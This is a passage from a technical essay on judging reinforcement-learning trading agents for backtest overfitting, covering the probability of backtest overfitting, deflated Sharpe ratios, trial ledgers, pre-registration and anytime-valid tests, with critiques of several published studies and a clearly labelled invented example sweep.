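However, a PBO near 50% doesn't prove that the agents lack skill. If they are all equally good, which one gets selected is still a matter of luck. Bailey and colleagues warn that a group of skilful strategies can have a high PBO for this reason.

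Bad agents have the opposite effect. Suppose 27 of 50 configurations are equally good and the other 23 always do worse. The winner on one half of the data always comes from the 27, and on the other half it is equally likely to rank anywhere in the top 27. Only two of those ranks are in the bottom half of the 50, so the PBO is 2/27, or about 7%. The researcher has learned to avoid the 23 bad settings but not how to choose among the other 27. Bailey and colleagues say that adding trials bound to fail biases the result, as does hiding trials that failed. A wide hyperparameter grid can include hopeless settings without anyone intending to bias the result.

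### Should a column be a seed, a checkpoint or a configuration?

Each column should represent one trial, which is a single run if the researcher may keep any run, or a configuration if the researcher chooses only among averages across seeds.

A researcher who chooses candidates by their seeds' average Sharpe ratio should calculate each seed's ratio on each half and then average those ratios, because averaging the seeds' daily returns would score them as an ensemble. CSCV can use these averages because it needs only one score per candidate on each half.

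If the columns are five seeds of one configuration, the PBO measures whether a seed that leads in some periods also leads in others. A value near 50% would suggest that the differences between seeds are luck, which is a good reason to average the seeds. It would not mean that the configuration is overfitted. But five columns are far too few for a reliable figure.

Checkpoints are harder to assign to columns. When a search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, Bailey and colleagues recommend giving a column only to its final outcome, not its intermediate steps. Always using a run's last checkpoint fits this rule. If the researcher instead chooses the checkpoint by its score, that choice is part of the selection, so CSCV should repeat it in every split by picking each run's best checkpoint on one half of the data and ranking those checkpoints on the other. Giving every checkpoint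 its own column would add many barely trained agents to the table, which could lower the PBO in the same way as the 23 bad configurations.

The returns should also come from dates on which the agents did not train, because CSCV repeats only the choice between finished agents, not their training. An agent that has memorised the training prices does well in every block of them, so the agents that memorised most would rank highest in both halves and the PBO would be low despite the overfitting.

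### Fifty configurations and ten cryptocurrencies

In 2022, Gort and colleagues published what appears to be the first use of PBO on reinforcement-learning trading agents. Their agents traded ten cryptocurrencies every five minutes and paid a 0.3% fee per trade. The training period ran from 2 February to 30 April 2022, and the test ran from 1 May to 27 June, a period in which the crypto market crashed twice.

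For each algorithm, the team tried 50 of the grid's 2,700 combinations of six hyperparameters. Fifty random draws have a 92% chance of including at least one setting from the best 5% of the grid.

The study scored each setting by combinatorial cross-validation, training new agents for every split. It divided the training period into five consecutive groups, held out each possible pair for validation, and trained on the other three. This produced ten splits, so testing 50 settings took 500 training runs. The study then retrained the setting with the best average validation result on the whole training period. This method tests each setting in several market conditions, but some agents train on prices from after their validation dates, which a real trader could not do.

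The team applied this method to three algorithms: PPO, SAC and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG). For comparison, they also selected one PPO agent by the walk-forward method, which uses a single validation period after training, and another by K-fold cross-validation, which holds out one of five groups at a time. They calculated each PBO from 14 blocks and rejected agents with a PBO of 10% or more.

The last column of the table is calculated. It shows the approximate loss on a mix of cash and the equal-weight portfolio with the same volatility as the agent:

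| Agent | PBO | Verdict | Test return | Equal weights at the same volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, K-fold | 7.9% | Accepted | −55.5% | −40% |
| PPO, combinatorial | 8.0% | Accepted | −35.0% | −23% |
| TD3, combinatorial | 9.6% | Accepted | −59.1% | −40% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Rejected | −49.4% | −32% |
| SAC, combinatorial | 21.3% | Rejected | −59.5% | −43% |
| Equal weights | – | – | −47.8% | −47.8% |

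### Did the less overfitted agents earn more?

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents had higher returns, but their results barely support this. They call the combinatorial PPO agent the least overfitted, but K-fold PPO had a slightly lower probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) and lost 20 percentage points more. TD3 passed the overfitting test but did about as badly as SAC, which failed it. The walk-forward agent also failed, yet it beat two of the three agents that passed.

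Across the five agents, the rank correlation between low PBO and high return is 0.5. A random ranking of five agents would give a correlation at least this high about 22% of the time (27 of 120 possible orderings). The accepted agents lost 50% on average and the rejected ones 54%, but without the combinatorial PPO agent, the accepted agents' average loss was 57%, worse than that of the rejected ones.

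That agent beat equal weighting by 13 points. Its volatility was less than half the equal-weight portfolio's, which suggests that it held a lot of cash while prices fell. An investor with about half their money in that portfolio and the rest in cash would have lost only about 23%. By this measure, all five agents did worse than a passive portfolio.

The agents also benefited from leaked future data. They sold everything when a crypto volatility index passed 90.1, a threshold Gort and colleagues set from the index's average during the two crashes in the test period.

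The 10% threshold is another weakness. Gort and colleagues mistakenly treat it as the chance of rejecting an agent that is not overfitted. The PBO is not a p-value, so a 10% cutoff doesn't produce a 10% error rate. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting models with a PBO above 5%, which would have eliminated all five agents, but that cutoff is also a convention rather than an error rate.

A low PBO could also have come from bad settings. The learning rates in the grid ranged from 0.000005 to 0.03, a factor of 6,000, so some of the 50 settings may have learned almost nothing or been unstable. If roughly half did badly in every period, a PBO of 8% would be weak evidence about the winner. No PBO calculated from February to April could have predicted the crashes in May and June either, because CSCV tests consistency only across the periods in the table.

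### Averaging returns from different dates

CSCV works only if the winning setting is chosen and judged on different dates, and Gort and colleagues' table probably doesn't meet this condition. Each setting has ten validation series, each covering two of the five groups. They averaged the ten series position by position and used the result as the setting's column in the table.

The rows still line up across columns, because each row averages the same dates for every setting. That satisfies the condition that Bailey and colleagues state. But a row no longer stands for a single date. If each series is in date order, the averaged column draws on the five groups like this:

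| Part of the column | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Second half | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Groups 2, 3 and 4 supply 60% of each half. Choosing the winner on the first seven blocks and testing it on the last seven therefore uses many of the same days twice. A setting that was lucky on one day in group 3 can benefit from that day in both halves, which makes the winner look more consistent and lowers the PBO. The size of this effect is unclear, because the agents behind the ten series trained on different data and would not all be lucky on the same days.

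The researcher could avoid the problem by keeping one row per five-minute period. Each group appears in four of the ten validation sets, so averaging the four returns for each period would produce a table that covers the whole training period once.

The columns also contain cumulative returns, measured from the start of each series. Unless the software converts them to per-period returns, an agent that gained 10% on the first day and nothing afterwards would look 10% ahead in every later block, which would also lower the PBO.

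The paper doesn't mention random seeds. If the seeds varied, averaging ten training runs per setting reduces their effect on the validation scores, but the final agent comes from a new run on the whole period. The 20-point gap between the two accepted PPO agents could therefore be due to their hyperparameters, their seeds or both.

### Later uses, and a low PBO where everything lost money

Few later published studies apply this method to reinforcement-learning traders, and the closest recent examples evaluate other kinds of system. *What survives honest evaluation?* examines strategies proposed by language models. Its software uses 16 blocks and gives every recorded strategy its own column, so the number of columns always equals the number of trials and nobody can drop losing strategies before the calculation.

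Outsiders can't calculate a PBO for most published agents. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* points out that CSCV needs the aligned returns of every candidate, but the papers it reviews mostly publish tables of averages.

*Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, the study of neural networks that rank stocks, does not use reinforcement learning, but it reports the PBO for two markets. Chen and colleagues compared 11 types of model on Tokyo stocks over 500 days, averaging five seeds for each, and found a PBO of 0.58. This is consistent with choosing the best model neither helping nor harming. A random choice among 11 models finishes at or below the median 6 times in 11, or 55% of the time, and their own software gave 0.53 on random strategies. They therefore go too far in describing the choice of the best model as worse than a random one.

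On US stocks, the PBO for nine types of model was only 0.15, although all nine lost money, with Sharpe ratios from −0.66 to −2.03. Some models evidently did less badly than others in most periods, so choosing the best one reduced the loss but didn't produce a profit.

### What the PBO and the deflated Sharpe ratio each measure

The PBO compares candidates with one another, while the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) compares the winner with the luck threshold. They can therefore disagree without either being wrong. With a large sweep and a long history, the typical results would be:

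| Sweep | PBO | DSR of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| No agent has skill | About 50% | Around 0.5 |
| All agents are equally skilled | About 50% | High |
| All agents lose money, some consistently less than others | Low | Near 0 |
| One agent is far better than the rest | Low | High |

A researcher deciding whether to trade needs the DSR or another test against a benchmark. The PBO is more useful for judging whether the sweep's ranking carries over to other market periods. If the PBO is near 50%, the researcher might as well choose the simplest configuration or combine several. Bailey and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the winner loses money on the other half of the data, which would reveal a case like the US stocks.

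Market movements that affect all agents equally don't change their ranking, so the PBO doesn't need the benchmark correction that the DSR needs for long-only agents. Differences in exposure still affect the ranking, however. If agents are ranked by total return and prices rise in every block, the agent with the most money invested ranks first in both halves, and the PBO is low even if no agent has skill.

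Both measures depend on a consistent definition of a candidate. Chen and colleagues used 11 seed-averaged columns for the PBO but counted all 55 individual runs for the DSR, which gave the best Tokyo model a DSR of 0.17. Counting only the 11 averages, and using their standard deviation of 0.17, would raise the DSR to about 0.40, still far below the 0.95 threshold.

The PBO is also no longer a valid estimate of overfitting if researchers select by it. Bailey and colleagues call it "a gross misuse" of their method to guide the search for a strategy with CSCV. A researcher who reruns a sweep with different grids until the PBO drops below 10% has selected a PBO that is low by luck. The configurations in the abandoned sweeps still count as trials if any of them could have been published.

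## What must be recorded and reported for the best agent to be judged?

Readers can judge the best agent only if they know which other candidates could have won, how the researcher chose among them, and how often anyone looked at the test window. AQR's *Machine Learning*, a page from an investment firm, gives the basic remedy for selection bias, which is to disclose the discarded intermediate results. Researchers can do that only if they saved those results, so they have to start keeping records when the search begins.

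### A ledger for a reinforcement-learning sweep

A trial ledger has one row for each run, including runs that failed:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Algorithm, inputs and hyperparameters, plus the versions of the code and data |
| Reward weights | Every coefficient, and whether an investor's instructions or a search determined it |
| Seed | The number, and whether the researcher planned the run before seeing earlier scores |
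| Checkpoint rule | Last checkpoint, best validation score or early stopping, and the number of checkpoints scored |
| Data windows | Exact dates for training, validation and testing, with the trading costs and benchmark |
| Return series | Dated returns after costs for the agent and the benchmark, in every window that produced a score |
| Outcome | Finished, crashed or abandoned, with the reason and the time |
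| Looks at the test window | The date, what the researcher saw and what they changed afterwards |

The return series take up the most storage, but they are still small. Two years of daily returns for all 3,000 policies in the earlier hypothetical sweep come to about 1.5 million numbers, or 12 megabytes. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a DSR or a PBO from average scores alone.

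Researchers need a rule for counting failed runs, preferably one written before training starts. If a computer crashes before a run has a score, the researcher can repeat the run with the same seed without adding a trial. A run still counts if it became unstable or the researcher stopped it because its early results looked bad, even if it has no final Sharpe ratio. *Can a search hold its own bar?* includes trials without a recorded Sharpe ratio in the number of trials but leaves them out of the variance calculation.

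A ledger is more credible if nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding new rows without overwriting old ones and storing a fingerprint of each trading rule. The fingerprint is a short identifier that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from the code and settings, and even a tiny edit almost certainly changes it. An auditor can then check that the published agent is the one the researcher registered before the test. Neither precaution can reveal experiments run before the ledger began.

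### One invented result, fully reported

Suppose the researcher tests the invented sweep of 30 configurations on a two-year window and publishes the one with the highest five-seed average. All scores are Sharpe ratios of returns in excess of the benchmark. A compact report would look like this:

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Selection rule | Highest five-seed average on the test window, using the last checkpoint |
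| Runs | 150 planned and finished, four of them repeated after computer crashes |
| Looks at the test window | One, after all the runs had finished |
| Winner's seed scores | 1.62, 1.31, 1.04, 0.72, 0.31 |
| Winner's mean and best | 1.00 and 1.62 |
| Nominal and effective number of trials | 30 and 14 (eigenvalue method) |
| Variance across the 30 averages | 0.09 |
| Luck threshold | 0.62 |
| DSR | 0.70 |
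| PBO | 38% |

The scores of the other 145 runs belong in an appendix or a data file. The threshold uses the nominal count of 30 because the measured variance may already reflect some of the similarity between configurations.

The DSR of 0.70 is calculated as if the mean of 1.00 came from a single agent, with a standard error of 0.71. An average over five seeds has a smaller error, about 0.55 in this sweep, which would raise the DSR to 0.76, still well short of 0.95. The PBO of 38% suggests that choosing the winner works only a little better in other periods than choosing at random. Publishing the best seed's 1.62 instead of the mean would not strengthen the case, because the best seed in an unskilled sweep should reach about 1.22.

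Researchers may object that they can't remember everything they tried before the sweep. Xu and colleagues agree that a log "cannot recover unrecorded exploration". CFA Institute (2016), summarising a method for correcting Sharpe ratios for multiple tests, lists the same weakness: someone has to assume how many tests took place. A researcher can show how much the assumption matters by reporting the DSR for several counts, here with the variance held constant:

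| Trials assumed | Luck threshold | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 1,300 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Forgotten trials can't change the conclusion in this example, because with two years of data the DSR would be below 0.95 even for a single trial. For a stronger result, the researcher could report the number of trials at which the DSR falls below 0.95.

Listing the grid before training also reduces reliance on memory. The plan for *Verify Claims, Not Scores* lists every permitted value of eight settings, which combine to give the 2,916 configurations in its trial count. That count includes the sweep but not any experiments that helped the developer choose the grid.

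### A complete ledger and no certified discoveries

*What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay's August 2026 study, used software that filled in the ledger automatically. A language model built each trading strategy from a list of approved inputs and rules, and a single program backtested and recorded every candidate. The model received results only from the design period. The study did not use reinforcement-learning agents, but the selection problem is the same.

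The main experiments used 453 large US stocks, with a design period of 2017–2021 and an evaluation period of 2022–2025. Another used 39 exchange-traded funds, with a design period of 2007–2016 and an evaluation period of 2017–2025. The backtests charged for commissions, spreads, market impact and borrowing shares. The table shows the best strategy from each search:

| Search | Trials | Sharpe ratio, design | DSR | PBO | Sharpe ratio, evaluation |
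|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, stocks | 102 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 1% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stocks | about 80 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 51% | −0.33 |
| Five shorter GPT-4.1 searches, stocks | 18 each | – | 0.15 to 0.29 | – | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Funds | 20 | 0.37 | – | 80% | −0.23 |

GPT-4.1's best strategy traded against recent price moves, taking trading volume into account. Its design ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding equal amounts of the stocks, but after 102 trials the luck threshold was 1.21. In the evaluation period the strategy gained 4.7% over four years, while holding the stocks gained 40.8%. The PBO was only 1%, so it did not indicate this decline. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner kept its high rank even as its profit nearly disappeared.

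Gençay certifies a strategy if the 95% confidence interval for its evaluation Sharpe ratio excludes zero. None of the discovered strategies passed. The procedure doesn't reject everything, since a fund tracking the S&P 500 passed with a ratio of 0.85 and an interval from 0.24 to 1.53, and an equal mix of the 39 funds passed with a ratio of 0.71 and an interval from 0.07 to 1.46.

But the comparison favours the passive investments, which passed on nine years of mostly rising markets, while the stock strategies had only four years. Over those four years the S&P 500 fund's ratio was 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.5, so it would probably have failed too. A portfolio with random weights came close to passing on the nine-year window, with a ratio of 0.55 and an interval from −0.06 to 1.18. Testing returns in excess of the benchmark would remove this advantage.

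### A strategy that could see tomorrow's prices

Gençay's planted strategy used the next day's return as an input and passed the DSR with a Sharpe ratio of 35. Luck contributed almost nothing to its score, so deflation had nothing to correct. Its ratio was 51.5 in the evaluation period because the leak was there too. According to the abstract, it also passed the PBO test, but the paper's tables give no PBO for it. A low PBO would be unsurprising, because a strategy with access to the next day's return should outperform the others in every part of the history.

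A partial leak might raise a Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 1.0, which would look like a good result, whereas anyone would question a ratio of 35. Gort and colleagues introduced a leak of this less obvious kind when they set their crash threshold using crashes from the test period. A learning agent can have a similar problem if its state includes the day's closing price and the simulator lets it trade at that price.

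Gençay keeps such inputs off the approved list so that the language model cannot choose them. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* labels every input with the time it became known. A reinforcement-learning ledger could store these times with the data version. Researchers can also delay every input by one more day and score the agent again. A collapse in performance would suggest a leak, although a real signal that fades within a day would produce the same result.

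### Fixing the choices, sealing the test or publishing every run

If a researcher fixes one configuration before seeing any results, there is only one trial and the luck threshold is zero. For a learning agent, the plan must also fix the number of seeds, the checkpoint rule and how to combine the scores. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), a study of how learning agents set prices, registered its hypotheses, test statistic and stopping rule before the first confirmatory run. Its archive holds the output of all 40 confirmatory runs and every exploratory run, and an appendix lists each departure from the plan.

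A fixed plan lowers the threshold a strategy must meet but does not improve the strategy. Gençay tested his own trading system on gold as a single registered trial. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.33 in the design period and −0.12 in the evaluation period, when holding gold had a ratio of 1.04.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) offers a rule for researchers who cannot settle on one definition: "Pre-register the band, or report the entire sweep." The paper adds that one result above zero among 35 overlapping definitions is what chance would produce. At a 5% error rate, 35 definitions with no real effect would yield 1.75 false positives on average.

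Another approach lets the researcher search freely on validation data but open the test window only once. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* kept its 2026 prices behind a software lock that logged every access and released the prices only after the researchers had frozen the analysis plan and code. The main model forecast stock moves from company news, and its forecasts had correlations of 0.055 and 0.065 with the actual moves in two validation quarters. The correlation fell to 0.020 in the sealed test, so two encouraging quarters in a row had been weak evidence of how the model would perform later.

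*Conformal Kelly* (2026), a study of position sizing, made several commitments before opening the window, including a single run, no retuning and no reporting of a favourable sub-period. It then reported two variants of each of its two configurations, with Sharpe ratios between 0.42 and 0.57 over 683 trading days. The standard error over that period is about 0.6, so none of the four results is good evidence of skill, but readers can see that nobody picked the best one.

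A lock cannot undo what other researchers have already learned from the same prices. Someone who chooses PPO, momentum indicators and large technology stocks after reading earlier papers benefits from a search that no single ledger records. Only prices from after the plan was fixed are free of this problem. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* registered a further test on news published from 22 October 2026, which had not been run when the paper was written.

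A simulated market can generate fresh test data immediately, but results on that data apply only to the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator* (2026) reports headline results only from a block of seeds never used in training or tuning.

Publishing every run lets readers apply their own corrections and does not require a sealed window. Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues give a good example in *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026). They asked whether a reward leads an agent to the investment policy its designer intended. In nine small simulated markets, they compared a short-sighted reward with one that allows for the agent's future decisions. They fixed the hyperparameters before a pilot with five seeds and kept them when they extended the experiment to 20 seeds.

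One study saved checkpoints at three stages but based its main comparison on the final one. It kept every run that reached that checkpoint and reported all seeds. The researchers knew the correct policy in these markets but did not use it to pick checkpoints. They also labelled one refinement of their error bounds as post hoc because they had added it after seeing the first results.

The new reward reduced the average distance from the correct policy from 0.61 to 0.25, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.33 to 0.39. Extending a pilot after seeing its results can produce false positives, but it could not plausibly produce a reduction this large. Tavakoli and colleagues report in their abstract that correcting the objective did not improve investment performance in a separate test, which used 432 months of US industry returns but not the trained agents.

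*M3FT* (2026), a study of agents that trade cryptocurrency futures, uses only four seeds but handles them correctly. It chooses checkpoints on validation data, averages six test episodes within each seed, and then reports the mean and standard deviation across seeds. Counting the 24 episodes as independent runs would have made the results look more precise than they were.

Researchers often object that extra seeds cost too much computing time. They can instead try fewer configurations. Both the luck threshold and the winner's likely skill depend on how the invented sweep divides its 150 runs. The last column assumes that the differences between configurations are real skill:

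| Division of 150 runs | Luck threshold | Winner's expected true advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 150 configurations, one seed each | 1.44 | 0.20 |
| 30 configurations, five seeds each | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 15 configurations, ten seeds each | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Halving the configurations and doubling the seeds lowers the threshold by more than a quarter without making the expected winner any worse.

### Tests that allow a look every day

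Researchers who check an agent's results every day and stop when the results look good will eventually get a false positive from an ordinary significance test. Anytime-valid tests remain reliable however often researchers check. Benhamou and colleagues built one, called Promote, for trading rules.

The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets every day that the rule will make money. The day's score, Y, is the rule's return after costs, divided by a scale fixed beforehand and limited to the range from −1 to 1. If the gambler stakes a share λ of the money each time, then

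money after the day = money before the day × (1 + λ·Y)

With λ = 0.1, a score of 0.5 turns $1 into $1.05. If the rule never has a positive expected score, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds over all days together, so the researcher can check daily and stop the first time the money reaches $20. Promote avoids choosing λ by averaging five gamblers, who stake between 2.5% and 35%.

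Multiple candidates share one error budget. A candidate with a share π must reach 1/(0.05π) dollars, so 24 candidates with equal shares must each reach $480. A candidate's returns count only if they come after its registration. Abandoning a candidate doesn't free its share, and a revised version needs a new share. Under these rules, researchers can invent new candidates in response to old results, as long as the shares never total more than one.

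In 3,000 simulated histories of 24 rules with no edge, repeated ordinary tests wrongly approved at least one rule in 94.5% of histories, and Promote approved none. The price is a long wait. The next table shows how often Promote detected a rule with a real edge within about 11 years:

| Annual edge before costs | Detected | Median wait when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 7.7% | 10.2 years |
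| 14.4% | 70.1% | 9.2 years |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 6.9 years |
| 28.8% | 100% | 4.2 years |

On real prices from 2015 to May 2026, none of 24 calendar rules, such as trading at the turn of the month, passed Promote's test. The best gambler reached $1.93. Only two of the rules made money on average, so this result is no evidence that the test rejected good rules.

Benhamou and colleagues' method shows why researchers should narrow a sweep before the test, although they did not test reinforcement-learning agents. If all 150 runs of the invented sweep entered with equal shares, each would have to reach $3,000. If the researcher chose one agent on validation data and registered only that one, it would have to reach $20. At the same steady rate of growth, reaching $3,000 takes about 2.7 times as long. An agent that retrains on a fixed schedule can count as one rule, but a researcher who changes its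 reward weights has to start again at $1. A successful test establishes only that the rule had an edge at some point after registration, and that edge may since have disappeared.

### How many years does a skilled agent need?

Deflation can also reject skilled agents simply because their record is short. Solving the formula for the probabilistic Sharpe ratio gives the number of returns, T, needed for 95% confidence that the true ratio exceeds the threshold SR0:

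T = 1 + (1 − γ₃·SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)·SR²) · (1.645 / (SR − SR0))²

For the invented result, the annual ratios of 1.00 and 0.62 are 0.0630 and 0.0391 per day. If returns are normally distributed, the formula gives about 4,700 trading days, or 19 years. A quick check in annual terms gives (1.645/0.38)² = 18.7 years. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* calls this figure the minimum track record length when the threshold is zero.

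The way the researcher arrived at the ratio of 1.00 makes a large difference:

| Source of the ratio of 1.00 | Threshold | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, chosen without using these data | 0 | 2.7 |
| Best of 15 configurations, ten seeds each | 0.45 | 9 |
| Best of 30 configurations, five seeds each | 0.62 | 19 |
| Best of 150 single-seed configurations | 1.44 | Never, at this ratio |

These figures assume that the threshold stays the same as the record gets longer, which is reasonable if the configurations differ in lasting ways. If they differ only by luck, their scores move closer together over a longer test and the threshold falls, so the best of the 30 would need about six years. Testing the winner on new data is quicker still if it keeps a ratio of 1.00, but selection has probably inflated that ratio, so it is likely to fall.

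Modest skill takes a long time to confirm, even without any selection. Gençay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of returns for its estimated ratio to be two standard errors above zero. His five shorter searches may include a case of real skill that the DSR rejected. All five found the same family of strategies, and their winners gained between 26% and 33% in the evaluation period. But a ratio of 0.65 over four years is only 1.3 standard errors above zero, and the searches used the same prices, so they aren't five independent confirmations.

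A cutoff of 0.95 for the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) suits a researcher who claims to have shown that an agent has skill. An investor deciding whether to risk a small sum while more data come in could reasonably accept a lower value, but can judge this only if the paper reports the DSR itself, not just whether the agent passed.
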